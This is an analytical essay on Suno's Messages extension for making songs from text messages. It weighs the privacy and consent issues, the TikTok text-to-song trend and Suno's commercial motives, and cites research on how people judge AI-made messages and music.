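The user has at least had the chance to read Suno's terms. The friend who complained about the landlord hasn't agreed to anything and may never have heard of Suno. The same is true of a child whose message a parent turns into a song, or a former partner whose old texts someone uses.

Suno encourages people to use such messages. *Turn Your Text Messages Into a Song*, its page for the TikTok trend, tells users they can paste a whole thread and illustrates the steps with a conversation with "Mom". Suno answers a question about whether it is safe to paste private messages by referring users to its privacy policy and suggesting that they "consider editing" anything sensitive first. This is reasonable advice for protecting the user's own secrets, but Suno does not suggest asking the other person in the conversation for permission.

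Suno's terms make the user responsible for consent. In the spring 2026 version, excerpted by ConductAtlas, users agreed that "no other licenses, permissions, consents or authorizations must be obtained" for Suno to use what they submit, whether to make a song or to train its models. Someone who pastes a friend's message without asking is therefore vouching for a permission they probably don't have. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026) quotes another clause from that spring that gave Suno a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence over the material. The *Provision record* also quotes the current terms, under which Suno pays nothing to the user "or any other provider of the Submissions". Suno therefore allows for the possibility that someone else supplied the words, at least when it comes to payment.

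In its community guidelines, Suno tells users not to share other people's private information, such as personal details and health information, without their consent. Many conversations contain both, so a user who follows the TikTok trend's instructions and pastes in a whole thread could easily break this rule.

One defence is that people have always shared each other's messages by forwarding them, reading them aloud or posting screenshots, usually without permission. Most friends would rather get a silly song about their landlord than have their complaint quietly forwarded to a stranger. If the song goes back to the person who wrote the words, that person finds out at once that they were used and can object. This is a good defence of the ordinary case, in which two friends share a joke and the text contains nothing sensitive.

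The comparison with a screenshot works less well for the other cases. A screenshot sent to one friend doesn't give a company a permanent licence or add to its training data. Suno may also add lines that nobody wrote, as it did for TechRadar's reporter, and listeners may not be able to tell which words the friend sent. Suno's 2024 notice let people request deletion of their information by email, but the former partner may never learn that the song exists, and Suno would presumably have filed the words under another person's account.

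The simplest remedy is to ask the friend before pasting their message, or to summarize it without names. "A song about a terrible landlord" tells Suno much less about the friend than the original message would, and it may work nearly as well for a 30-second joke.

### Cloned voices and cruel songs

People can misuse someone's voice in a song as well as their words. Suno's Voices feature, which the company has not announced for Messages, lets users set up their own singing voice. They can record themselves, upload a recording or choose a track from their Suno library, from which the system extracts the vocal. Music Business Worldwide reports that these voices are private by default and that only the account holder can generate songs with them.

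Suno's terms from spring 2026, in another excerpt from ConductAtlas, allow people to model only their own voice. Suno can remove a voice it decides belongs to someone else. The main safeguard is the random phrase that the user speaks and Suno compares with the singing, so an old recording of a friend at karaoke should not be enough. A user might still persuade the friend to read the phrase aloud, or generate it in the friend's voice with another company's voice-cloning program. Suno has not published figures on how often such tricks succeed.

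The check also applies only to Voices. The Messages extension accepts a voice memo as a prompt, and Suno has not described any way of verifying whose voice it contains. Someone could play a friend's voice message into the microphone, and Suno has not said whether the resulting song would sound like the friend.

People who use Voices give Suno sensitive data. Under the June privacy notice, Suno may use biometric information, meaning measurements that can identify a person, to train its models and may share it with affiliates and service providers.

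RouteNote's *Suno sets out new responsible AI principles amid AI music controversy* reports that, as a further protection for famous musicians, Suno replaces artists' names in prompts with descriptions of musical characteristics. Some artists consider Suno's protections inadequate and are suing it over the use of their identities. Private people have even less protection, because a filter for well-known names will not stop a song that mocks a coworker named Dave.

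A cruel song about someone would break Suno's rules if it amounted to harassment. The community guidelines forbid bullying, impersonation, hate speech and sexually explicit content, and Suno can warn, suspend or ban people who break them. But Suno wrote these rules for public posts, and its reporting button is attached to posts and comments. A song in a group chat has a small audience, perhaps all of them in on the joke, and its target may not be among them. A target who got hold of the song could email Suno. The extension makes this kind of use possible, but that doesn't show how often it happens. People also sent insults by text long before AI, though a catchy chorus is easier to remember and repeat than a typed insult.

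Children are the most likely to suffer from this. Suno's current terms, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Suno Terms of Service*, set a minimum age of 13 for an account. Users aged 13 to 17 have also needed a parent's consent since 3 September, according to a machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). TextTunes, however, is rated 4+ on the App Store.

Because both people need Suno, its age limit applies to the recipient too. A grandmother cannot send a birthday song to a nine-year-old through the extension unless the child breaks the terms by using the app. The limit covers only people who use Suno, so it does not protect a nine-year-old whose messages an adult pastes in. Parents can keep the extension out of a teenager's chats by switching it off in the iPhone's settings, which have a separate control for each iMessage app.

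## The case for the feature: making songs as play and conversation

Most of the songs people text each other will be jokes about things like dinner, sent to friends who are likely to get them, and will be neither cruel nor worth leaking. Suno has not published an argument for the Messages extension, but Mikey Shulman had made most of one by mid-May 2026, two months before the launch, when he explained to Sequoia Capital why he thinks people use Suno.

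### Making songs for fun

Shulman mainly argues that making a song is itself the entertainment. Before Suno, he said, nearly all of the world's eight billion people only listened to music. Most Suno users make songs because they enjoy being creative and then hearing the result, rather than to use the songs elsewhere. He compared this to cooking at home, which people do even though a restaurant would serve them a better meal. He also compared it to playing video games and to using Claude Code, a programming tool, to build small programs that nobody else will need. He calls all of this "creative entertainment".

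If Shulman is right, it is a mistake to judge a texted song by whether a stranger would want to hear it. He said he had made two songs with his five-year-old the day before the interview. He accepted that practically nobody else would care to hear them, but they meant a lot to him. A song about who forgot to book the restaurant would also interest very few people, and in Messages those people are already in the chat.

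Shulman also argues that music is an unusually social medium that has become less social over the last 30 years. People at a concert watch the performers but enjoy it largely because of the crowd, whereas a full cinema adds less to a film. He thinks this is because people communicated by voice long before they could write. Music is now so common, he says, that it is often in the background. Some of his fondest memories are of making music with friends, including band practice with no audience. Many friends now keep in touch mainly through a group chat, so a chat is a sensible place for them to make music together.

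Shulman gave no figures to show that music has become less social. The claim is plausible for people who stream music through headphones, but less so for concerts, his own example of social music. The case for the extension doesn't depend on it, though, because friends could enjoy sending each other songs even if music were as social as ever.

His two claims are also in tension. If all the fun is in making the song, users don't need to send it to anyone, and Suno's ordinary app is enough. The extension adds something only if people want to share the result. The cooking comparison helps here, because people cook for guests as well as for themselves, and having guests is part of the pleasure. When Shulman said that users don't take their songs elsewhere, he probably meant that they don't release them or use them in other projects, which doesn't rule out playing one to a friend.

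### Nine in ten users

Shulman supports his claim about creativity by saying that 90 percent of Suno's users create something on any given day. Suno has not published how it counts these users, so the figure may include people who abandon a single attempt after five seconds.

Even if the figure is exact, it is less impressive than it sounds, because people mostly open Suno to make a song, just as they mostly open a camera app to take a picture. The figure is good evidence that Suno is not primarily a listening service like Spotify, but it doesn't show why people make songs, since a songwriter working on a demo counts the same as a father making a birthday joke.

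A little evidence from outside the company roughly fits Shulman's claim that people come to Suno for fun. *Suno Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives*, from the software directory Tools.us.org, sorted 100 App Store reviews from late October and early November 2026 by keyword. The most common praise, in 31 reviews, was that people enjoyed the app or recommended it. Only three reviews praised it for writing, images or creative work. Keyword counts are crude, however, and people who write reviews are not typical users.

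The 90 percent also leaves out everyone who didn't open Suno that day. Users make 7 million songs a day, and many make several, so fewer than 7 million people make one on a given day. That is at most about 7 percent of the more than 100 million people who have ever tried Suno. Making songs is a daily habit for only a small minority of them, though plenty of popular apps would look similar, since people try many apps once.

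If the extension succeeds, it could lower Shulman's figure, because a friend who installs Suno to hear a song, laughs and doesn't reply would count as a user who created nothing that day.

### The text-to-song trend

The best evidence that people want to make songs out of their messages comes from TikTok and Instagram, where the text-to-song trend took off in April 2026. Upworthy's *Mom turns texts from teenage son into an emo ballad* names Marcus Leshock, a WGN-TV reporter, as one of the early prominent participants, but Upworthy could not establish who started the trend. Many parents joined in. Upworthy puts the number at hundreds of thousands but gives no source.

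One of these parents, a hairstylist from San Diego named Mandi Mansour, filmed herself in her car singing along to her teenager's texts. The lyrics included "Can I get Canes or Taco Bell?" and a request for ten dollars that soon dropped to seven. Like many of the other parents, she had Suno set the texts to the pop-punk and emo of the early 2000s, a style known for dramatizing teenage feelings. She knew the words without looking at the screen, so she had evidently played the song many times.

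Justice Washam, a travel agent in Illinois, had the biggest success reported in detail. She turned her 11-year-old daughter's texts into a song in the style of Avril Lavigne, and it reached 9.8 million views. According to Shopifreaks' *Suno app downloads quadruple* (2026), a summary of a Rolling Stone article, she also gained nearly 200,000 followers and earned about $4,000 in a month from advertising on her longer TikTok videos.

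Professional musicians joined in too. The British singer Ama used Suno to make a song called "Fr u busy?" from an ex's texts, including one saying she reminds them of their grandmother. She mouthed along to it on camera, according to Complex's *British Singer Ama Took an Ex’s Text Messages and Made a Song*. Ama had released an album and several singles, so she could have written and sung the song herself, but she used Suno for fun.

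The trend brought Suno a lot of new users. Shopifreaks reports that the app's US downloads quadrupled in a week in April, and that it was briefly the most downloaded music app in Apple's US and UK stores. RouteNote, citing the trade publication Music Ally, also reports the fourfold rise, but both accounts are second-hand and may rely on the same Rolling Stone article. Neither gives the number of downloads before or after. In *The Next Chapter for Suno* (2026), Shulman wrote that viral trends had helped take the app to first place in the App Store's music category in dozens of countries. He had an interest in saying so, but a false claim would have been easy to catch because App Store rankings are public.

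Suno encouraged the trend once it was under way. It had compiled 16 text-to-song clips in a playlist, *Trending*, by 22 April, and it also made a how-to video. Shopifreaks reports that Suno's product team took about a week to build a tool that partly automates turning screenshots into songs. By early June, Suno was suggesting in its App Store description that users make a rap from the texts in a group chat. This promotion presumably enlarged the trend, but Suno seems to have followed its users. Other developers saw the same demand. Besides TextTunes, the App Store has *Jam AI*, whose developer invites users to upload a screenshot of their texts and get back a "hilarious rap song or a dramatic ballad".

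### Dinner plans as a duet

What Suno adds to people's words is clearer in an ordinary conversation than in a viral hit. The TechRadar reporter whose dinner plans became a pop duet had been texting his wife. He wanted to order in because it was cold, and she was tired after a long week and chose a favourite film to rewatch. He called the exchange "not scintillating".

The two singing parts, the sushi chorus, and the extra lines all came from Suno. The reporter found the song a little repetitive and would not have mistaken it for a chart hit, but the chorus stuck in his head.

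The example supports Shulman's view that a song can be fun without being good, but it fits his cooking comparison badly because the reporter only pasted in some text and waited, with nothing like a cook's chopping and tasting. Most of his pleasure seems to have come from being surprised by the song rather than from making it.

Users can do more than he did. He recommends keeping lines short so Suno can find a rhythm, repeating phrases that should become the chorus, and asking explicitly for a duet. Suno supplied the tune for Mansour's song, but the comic idea came from her choice of texts and genre. Begging for fast food is funny as an emo ballad and would be less funny as smooth jazz.

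RouteNote borrows a better comparison from Rolling Stone, which asked whether AI music was the next Snapchat filter. Someone who sends a friend a selfie with dog ears chooses the picture, the filter and the moment. Those choices are enough for a joke, even though the sender doesn't claim to have drawn the ears. A song made with Suno can likewise be play even if the sender did very little of the composing, though the friend may not enjoy getting it.

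### From screenshots to the extension

Before July, people who wanted to turn a chat into a song had to move the words out of the chat, then move the song back if they wanted their friends to hear it there. In June Suno shortened the first step for people who had an idea saved on their phone, and the extension later shortened the second.

| Method | What the user does | Where the song ends up |
|---|---|---|
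| Screenshot (the April trend) | Takes a screenshot, copies the text from it, pastes it into Suno's website, generates the song and downloads it | In an MP3 file that anyone can play |
| Notes and Voice Memos (4 June) | Shares a note or recording with the Suno app and generates the song there | In the Suno app |
| Messages extension (15 July) | Opens Suno in the chat, types, pastes or records a prompt, generates the song and sends it | In the chat, for friends who have Suno |

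The screenshot method relies on Live Text, an iPhone feature that recognises words in pictures. Suno suggests adding a style such as "acoustic sad girl" to the pasted text, then using a video editor to make each text bubble appear as the singer reaches it. Suno says the whole process takes about 60 seconds, which is optimistic because it also says that generating the song alone takes just under a minute.

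With the June update, the app puts text shared from Notes straight into the lyrics box, according to Suno's release note. This is useful to someone who has already written down a verse, but it doesn't help them send the finished song to a friend. KNTS saw the extension as the next attempt to let people turn an idea into a track faster.

The extension is the quickest of the three methods for a one-line idea or a single message that the user can copy and paste. It helps less with a real exchange because it cannot read the chat. The TechRadar reporter would still have had to copy both his own texts and his wife's to get a duet. For a long conversation, the screenshot method is still better, since it produces a full song that friends without Suno can play.

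The Messages extension appears to lack the two features that Shulman, Suno's chief executive, thought would do most to make AI songs social. He told Sequoia Capital that he might one day send a friend "a template for a song" for the friend to riff on and send back. He also thought a song means much more to a friend who can hear the sender's own voice in it, even if another voice sings better. Suno's instructions for Messages explain how friends can answer a song with a new one, but not how they can change the song they received. Suno's Voices feature would let senders use their own voices, but it is not among the functions announced for Messages.

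### What Suno stands to gain

Suno also has a commercial reason to put its service in people's chats. On 3 June, six weeks before the launch, it announced that it had raised more than $400 million from investors led by Bond Capital, at a valuation of $5.4 billion, up from $2.45 billion seven months earlier. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno raises over $400 million, pushing valuation to $5.4 billion*, early reports in May had put the round at a little over $250 million, so the sum grew considerably in the weeks after the text-to-song trend took off. Suno has not said the trend was the reason, but Shulman mentioned it in the announcement, along with families who turn group chats and inside jokes into songs.

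The new valuation is 18 times the $300 million in annual revenue that Suno reported in February. Investors who pay that much expect the company to become far larger. Daegwon Chae, a partner at Bond Capital, told Bloomberg that Suno opens up a part of the entertainment market based on "active participation", which is also Shulman's argument.

An extension that asks recipients to install the app could bring in new users cheaply. How many depends on how many friends without Suno each sender texts, and on what share of them install it. Multiplying the two gives the number of new users per sender, *k*. If the new users go on to send songs at the same rate, and *k* is below 1, then

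new users = senders × (*k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …) = senders × *k* / (1 − *k*)

Suppose, for illustration, that each sender texts three friends who don't have Suno and one friend in ten installs it. Each sender then brings in an average of 0.3 new users, so *k* is 0.3. At that rate, 1,000 senders bring in 300 people, who bring in 90, who bring in 27, and so on, for a total of about 429 new users. If *k* reached 1, each group of new users would be at least as large as the last, and the feature would keep spreading until no one was left who was willing to install it.

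New users are worth little to Suno unless some of them pay. Its roughly 2 million subscribers are about 2 percent of the people who have used the service, and each brings in about $150 a year. At that rate, the 429 new users would include about nine subscribers, who would bring in about $1,300 a year in total. They may subscribe less often than Suno's other users, because the free plan is enough for most people who only want to text jokes. The extension would need a very large number of senders to matter to a company of Suno's size.

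The result depends on how many friends agree to install the app. Mendes thought downloading a free app shouldn't be a major hurdle for people who have fun making AI songs. That is probably true of the senders, but the recipients may not have shown any interest in AI songs, and Shulman himself told Sequoia Capital that the average consumer won't put up with "rough edges".

Suno also has to keep its existing users. Shulman said it was unclear how much a good model protects a company, since Google can outspend Suno and will probably catch up, so he puts more weight on the product around the model. If a group of friends use Suno to send each other songs, each has a reason to keep using it even if another company has a better model.

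*TikTok Threatens Standalone Music Apps*, by the research firm Sacra, identifies a related weakness. Suno has to draw people into its own app or a partner's product, such as Copilot, while TikTok could offer song generation on the same screen where people already make their videos. Instagram did something similar in October when it added AI songs to direct messages. Suno's extension, like its connector for Claude and ChatGPT, puts the service in an app people already use, without Suno having to own that app.

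None of this counts against the feature, since companies routinely make money from things people enjoy. But it is a reason to be careful with Suno's evidence. The company chose which figures to publish while it was raising money, and it has published none about Messages.

### Public jokes and private ones

The trend is weaker evidence for the Messages extension than it appears, because the people who made it popular were performing in public. Most of Washam's viewers had never met her daughter and enjoyed the song because it sounded like their own children. Upworthy found that nearly all the teenagers' texts in these songs were about food or money, and that parents were asking each other whether they had the same kid. RouteNote also attributes the appeal to familiarity rather than polish.

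In a private chat, the sender gets no followers, advertising money or reassurance from thousands of other parents. The joke also changes, because a teenager who asks for seven dollars would probably rather get the money than have the request sent back as a pop-punk chorus, though they may find the song funny.

TikTok is a poor place to look for songs based on private jokes. A song about a friend who is always late would mean nothing to strangers, so few people would post it, but his friends might love it. Suno was promoting songs written for one person long before the TikTok trend. In February 2024, it invited users to make a song for their Valentine, according to its blog index. Demand for private songs may be higher than the trend suggests, or much lower. Suno could tell from its own records, but it has not released them.

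The extension's 30-second songs seem long enough for a joke made from a few texts, despite the worry that they are too short. The first three clips from the trend on Suno's own playlist last 20, 23 and 28 seconds.

### Fashion or habit?

People who download an app during a craze often stop using it when the craze ends. In October 2025, six months before the trend, Appfigures' *Users Show AI for Music is Magical With Their Wallets* (2025) praised Suno's growth because it was not "a TikTok-fueled download spike that fades in a week". The analytics firm estimated that revenue had risen steadily since July 2024 as subscribers kept paying each month. Suno had therefore built a lasting business before people began setting teenagers' texts to pop-punk. But those subscribers had come for other reasons, so their loyalty doesn't show how long the people who arrived in April will stay.

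Shulman told Bloomberg in June that engagement was up and cancellations were down, but he gave no numbers in the remarks that Music Business Worldwide reported. Only paying users can cancel, and many of those who came for the trend presumably used the free plan, so they could leave without being counted as cancellations.

Suno's own history gives some reason to doubt that people will want to keep making songs inside a chat service. Shulman expected the song generator to stay on Discord for some time, but when Suno released a fairly basic website, 90 percent of the traffic moved there within five days. Nearly everyone preferred a place designed for making songs. The comparison is imperfect because the early Discord users were enthusiasts trying a new tool, whereas people open Messages to talk to someone they know. Still, anyone who comes to enjoy making songs in Messages may soon want the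 full app, with its longer songs and better controls, and Suno would probably be happy with that.

The only useful figures since the launch are App Store rating counts, a rough guide to how many people are installing the app. Suno had about 158,000 ratings in early May 2026, according to its App Store page, and 389,949 on 6 November, according to Tools.us.org. It gained an average of nearly 9,000 ratings a week between those dates. In the week before 6 November it gained 5,883, about a third below that average but more than three times the weekly average of roughly 1,600 from the iPhone app's release in July 2024 to early May 2026.

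A single week may not be typical, and an app can collect more ratings by prompting users for them more often. Suno also released v6 and opened Voices to free users during those months, and either could have attracted people who never text anyone a song. With those reservations, the ratings suggest that interest in Suno declined somewhat after the spring and summer but did not collapse. They don't show whether the people who texted a friend a song in July were still doing it in November.

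## The case against it: a song that took no effort

Kris Holt, who covered the launch for Engadget, thinks friends should sing to each other instead of sending generated songs. Anyone can "make up a song about a dinner reservation or whatever", Holt wrote, and send it as a voice note, which would be "infinitely more meaningful" than anything Suno could generate. Holt would think less of a friend who sent a generated song, and already thinks less of people who keep sending AI images after Holt has asked them to stop. Holt was glad that recipients need the Suno app, because that makes hearing one of these songs less likely.

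The article is only a few paragraphs long and doesn't set out the argument in full. The argument works only if people care how much effort a friend made and know, or can hear, that AI made the song. The generated song also has to replace one the friend would otherwise have sung in a voice note, rather than just a thumbs-up.

No experiments were found on AI songs sent between friends or on AI-made gifts. The closest research is on messages written with AI, some of them from friends, and on how people respond to AI music made by strangers.

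### What effort tells a friend

People tend to judge a thing by the work they believe went into it, a habit psychologists call the "effort heuristic." *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments, links this habit to a loss of trust in people who disclose that they used AI, because recipients take it as a sign of low effort and insincerity.

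*AI can help write a message to a friend* (Ohio State University, 2023) describes an early experiment on friendship by Liu, Kang and Wei. They gave 208 people a story about a close friend who offered support, gave advice or marked a birthday, either alone, with AI or with another person's help. Participants thought the friend who used AI had made less effort, and they felt less satisfied with the friendship and less sure of it. The researchers found no significant difference between help from AI and help from a person, so a birthday song that a friend asked someone else to write might have disappointed people too.

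Later experiments found that people judged others much more harshly for using AI. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) asked 647 Americans to read an email from someone called Alex. Each person read a thank-you from a close friend, a job application or feedback from a colleague. Zhu and Molnar told one group that Alex had written every word and another that a chatbot had, though the emails were the same. The second group rated Alex 1.69 standard deviations lower on traits such as sincerity and thoughtfulness. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average person in the chatbot group thought less of Alex than about 95 percent of the other group did.

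Zhu and Molnar repeated the experiment seven months later with 654 people and some messages closer to ordinary chat, including texts apologising for a cancelled dinner. Dolan (2026) reports in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* that two beliefs fully accounted for the penalty. Participants thought that the sender had made less mental effort and that the message reflected the sender's feelings less accurately. The analysis can't completely settle the cause, since people who already dislike a sender may rate everything about them lower.

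The penalty also depends on the task. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes six studies by Claessens, Veitch and Everett with 3,935 British participants. Participants judged people most harshly for using AI for love letters, apologies and wedding vows, and much less harshly for using it for computer code and schedules. Giving good reasons for using AI, or being honest about it, did not remove the penalty. A song about who forgot to book the restaurant is personal, but much less serious than a wedding vow.

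*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing that kind of message, because it included some unfriendly ones. In the study, 280 people read a text from a man called John about a neighbourhood event. Half of them also saw a label saying AI had helped write parts of it. All the participants then rated John's warmth from 1 to 7.

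| John's text | Warmth without the label | Warmth with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label lowered John's ratings by about 0.9 standard deviations when he said thanks and 1.3 when he apologised. The small gains when he boasted or blamed were not statistically significant. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that people treat a message written with AI as weaker evidence about the sender, whether it reflects well or badly on them.

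In a smaller study of 119 people, they measured this directly. Participants estimated how likely a warm person would be to send the message (*W*) and how likely a cold person would be (*C*), and the researchers calculated

strength of the signal = *W* / (*W* + *C*)

A result of 0.5 means the message is not evidence either way. John's apology averaged 0.75 without the label and 0.50 with it, so people learned nothing about his warmth from the labelled apology.

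In the larger study, the researchers also asked participants why John had used AI. Of the 145 reasons they gave, 73 were that he needed help finding the words, 11 were that he was lazy and nine were that he lacked regard for the other person. Most participants therefore judged John more kindly than Holt would judge a friend who used Suno.

These results suggest that an AI-generated song teasing a friend for always being late would do the sender little harm, since teasing is closer to blame than to thanks. An AI-generated country song apologizing for being late would do more harm. But Khadpe and colleagues did not test jokes, and teasing between friends is usually a sign of affection, which using AI might also weaken.

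Some people see AI use as a sign of effort. Most of those interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* (2026) felt that a person who asked AI how to talk to them was taking the relationship seriously. One nearly cried when she learned that her mother had asked AI for this kind of advice. Only a few thought it insincere. However, all the interviewees used AI for such advice themselves, and asking AI how to approach a daughter is different from having it write the message.

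Time alone doesn't explain Holt's preference either. Singing a silly line into a phone takes perhaps 20 seconds, while typing a prompt, waiting and refreshing twice could take several minutes. Zhu and Molnar draw on a theory that explains it better, which holds that a signal is more credible when it is hard to fake, easy to verify and requires the sender to give up or risk something. A voice note does well on all three, because the friend knows the voice and the singer has risked some embarrassment. A generated song usually has an artificial voice that the friend doesn't know.

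### Would the friend know?

The penalties above apply when people know that AI was involved. In Zhu and Molnar's first experiment, a third group wasn't told how Alex had written the email. Their ratings were almost the same as those of the group who knew Alex had written it, differing by 0.07 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Yet 46 percent of all participants said they had used AI to write or edit a message in the past two weeks.

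A fourth group learned only that a chatbot might have written the email. Zhu and Molnar assumed that these people would weigh the two possibilities:

rating when unsure = (1 − *p*) × rating if human + *p* × rating if AI

Here *p* is the probability that AI wrote it. The average ratings were 0.13 when people were unsure who wrote it, 0.39 for a human and −0.94 for AI, which gives *p* = (0.39 − 0.13) / (0.39 + 0.94), or about 0.2. For the thank-you from a close friend, *p* was 0.18, so even with a hint, people mostly trusted that a friend had written it.

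Someone who receives a song through Suno's extension can tell it was made with AI, because playing it requires the Suno app. Holt's objection therefore fits the extension better than it fits most AI messages, whose senders can avoid mentioning that they used AI. They may well want to, since *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) found that writers saw much less need than readers did to disclose AI use.

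The disclosure may spare senders some discomfort. PsyPost's *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine’s Day could be disastrous* describes five experiments in which people who imagined using AI for birthday cards, love letters and similar messages felt guiltier than those who imagined writing them themselves. It attributes the guilt to presenting the words as one's own, which is hard to do in a bubble with Suno's name on it.

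Whether people can recognise AI music by ear matters more when users download songs from Suno's website and send them as ordinary files. The best-known figure comes from a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries that Ipsos ran for the streaming company Deezer (2025). Participants listened to three tracks, two made by AI and one by humans, and 97 percent failed to identify them correctly.

The 3 percent pass rate is less informative than it sounds. Participants had to identify all three tracks correctly to pass, which someone guessing by coin flip would do 12.5 percent of the time. Because participants did worse than chance, something in the particular clips probably misled them. The human track was an excerpt from a 1970 album by the British rock band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025),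 and its age may have misled listeners. Deezer also promotes its own tool for detecting AI music, so it had a reason to publicise how badly people did.

*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports a more careful test, using songs that Suno users had posted on Reddit. In it, 308 listeners heard pairs of songs, one by AI and one by humans. Among those who picked one song as the AI's, 53 percent were right when the pairs were random, no better than guessing. When the two songs were similar, 66 percent were right, and 75 percent if the songs had lyrics. Listeners often mentioned the voice when explaining their choice.

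These results have two weaknesses when applied to texted songs. Figueiredo and colleagues excluded songs that users had tagged as memes, because they were comic and distinctive, but those are the Reddit songs most like a joke sent to a group chat. The songs also dated from February 2025 or earlier, and Scientific American noted that Suno had a better model by the time the study appeared. Suno has released several more since, so listeners would probably find current songs harder to spot.

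In practice, the recipient has clues besides the sound of the song. If a man who has never played an instrument sends his wife a fully produced duet about last night's sushi, she won't need to study the vocals to know that AI made it.

### Does knowing spoil the song?

People can think less of the sender and still enjoy the song, so each reaction needs its own evidence. Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025), in *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, played AI instrumentals to 178 people. Those who believed they were hearing film soundtracks rated their liking for the music at 3.18 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.88 among those who knew that AI had composed it.

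The gap shrank to 0.21 points and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for attitudes to AI, personality and musical tastes. That doesn't rule out a real gap, because the plausible range, −0.02 to 0.43, still included the original one. The choice of generator made a bigger difference, as Suno's tracks scored 0.59 points higher than those from its competitor Stable Audio. Someone who dislikes AI as much as Holt seems to would probably enjoy a Suno song less than most people, with or without a label.

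Labeling music as AI-made may also affect how much listeners imagine. In *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, Sarah Wu and Kevin Holmes found that people made up fewer and less engaging stories to the same music when they believed a computer had composed it. A song about a shared dinner may be less affected, because the lyrics supply the story and the friends were there.

The type of music matters too. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, a review of such experiments, cites one in which an AI label lowered people's liking for classical excerpts but not consistently for electronic music. The reviewers suggest that the label lowers liking more when people expect human expression, and few people expect much of that from a pop-punk song about tacos.

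Other research suggests that people can enjoy AI music but be reluctant to admit it. The University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music* (2026) reports three studies by Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe. When asked in general terms, 88 percent of people preferred music by humans. But within 60 seconds of listening, they rated a song just as highly when its label credited AI. They remained 15 to 25 percent less willing to endorse AI music, even when they enjoyed it. A friend might therefore enjoy a texted song but not want to pass it on.

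People who aren't told who made a work tend to credit it to a human if they like it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether humans or AI had made each of 50 pictures. The 9,152 who also judged their own favourite were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite. Even among those most hostile to AI art, 47 percent chose an AI picture as their favourite. If the same holds for music, a critic could love a friend's generated song until learning that AI made it.

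In these studies, using AI hurts people's opinion of the sender more than their enjoyment of the song. The measures are too different to compare exactly, but the research supports Holt's claim about thinking less of the friend more strongly than the idea that the song itself must be worse.

### Whose words, and whose tune?

Holt treats all songs made with Suno alike, though a sender can put quite different things into them.

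| What the sender supplies | Words | Tune | Closest experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's text, for Suno to sing word for word | The friend's | Suno's | AI-labelled instrumentals |
| A short prompt, such as "a song about a terrible landlord" | Suno's | Suno's | AI-written messages |
| A hummed melody | Suno's or the sender's | The sender's, if Suno keeps it | Blind tests of melodies by humans and AI together |

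The objection best fits a song made from a short prompt. Such a song is much like Alex's email, where the chatbot wrote everything and Alex changed nothing. The large penalty Zhu and Molnar found applies most directly here, although a friend who gets a comic song may not judge it as they would a thank-you letter.

The objection that a machine invented the words doesn't apply when Suno sings a friend's complaint word for word. Some evidence suggests that people value this closeness to real speech. *From Daily Song to Daily Self* (2026), a study of deaf and hard-of-hearing people who made songs with AI, found that seven participants especially liked plain lyrics that stayed close to their own words, without extra metaphors or drama. But they were making songs about themselves, not receiving them from friends.

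Experiments on partial AI help have had mixed results. Zhu and Molnar cite earlier work in which people minded an AI-assisted apology less if AI had only translated it or corrected the grammar. But Khadpe and colleagues found a clear penalty even when the label mentioned only "parts" of the message. Neither finding covers a song with lyrics written entirely by a person and music generated by AI.

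A hummed tune is the closest to Holt's voice note, because the sender sings into the phone in both cases. But Suno replaces the voice, which may be what the friend would have liked most, and it may not keep the melody. In *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, Chang and Jing (2026) asked 71 people with musical training whether each of 18 melodies was made by humans, by AI or by both together. The participants' answers were only very weakly related to the correct ones. The friend is therefore unlikely to recognize the tune as the sender's own, and the sender would have to mention it to get any credit.

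### What the song replaces

Liu, Kang and Wei; Zhu and Molnar; and Khadpe and colleagues all compared an AI message with one the sender had written alone, and found that the personal message was better. None of them included a group whose friend sent nothing, so we can't tell from their results whether a generated message is better than silence.

Few people seem likely to text their friends homemade songs, although no known survey confirms this. The TechRadar reporter probably would not have sung his dinner plans to his wife without Suno. For most senders, the song probably replaces a plain text, an emoji or nothing at all. Holt's complaint about replacement is stronger for people who can write and sing their own songs, such as Ama.

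Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by asking people to send a friend a voice note, a Suno song or an ordinary text about the same dinner, then asking the friends what they thought of the message and the sender. If the song did better than the text but worse than the voice note, Holt would be right that the voice note is more meaningful but wrong to think less of the person who sent the song.

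### "Slop" and the notebook

Critics of AI music often call it "slop". When Sequoia Capital asked Mikey Shulman about the word, he complained that people throw it around "without any meaning". He said some people use it for streaming fraud, where the fraud is the problem and the use of AI is "an implementation detail". He wasn't sure he cared if people used the word for the songs he had made with his five-year-old.

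The word does have a fairly clear meaning for some listeners. Participants in the study by Stammer and colleagues used it to describe a flood of poor music that is too easy to make. Shulman responds that people said the same when teenagers began making beats on laptops, and that the result was more bad music but also more great music. Both sides are talking mainly about public platforms. Sending one song to one friend doesn't add to that flood, though someone who sends six a day to a group chat could quickly become tiresome.

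Shulman's family songs are good evidence that AI music can matter to people. They are a weaker reply to Holt, because the child helped make them. Someone who gets a song in Messages had no part in making it and may see only that the sender typed a sentence. It is also inconsiderate to send AI material to someone who has asked not to get it, however much work went into it.

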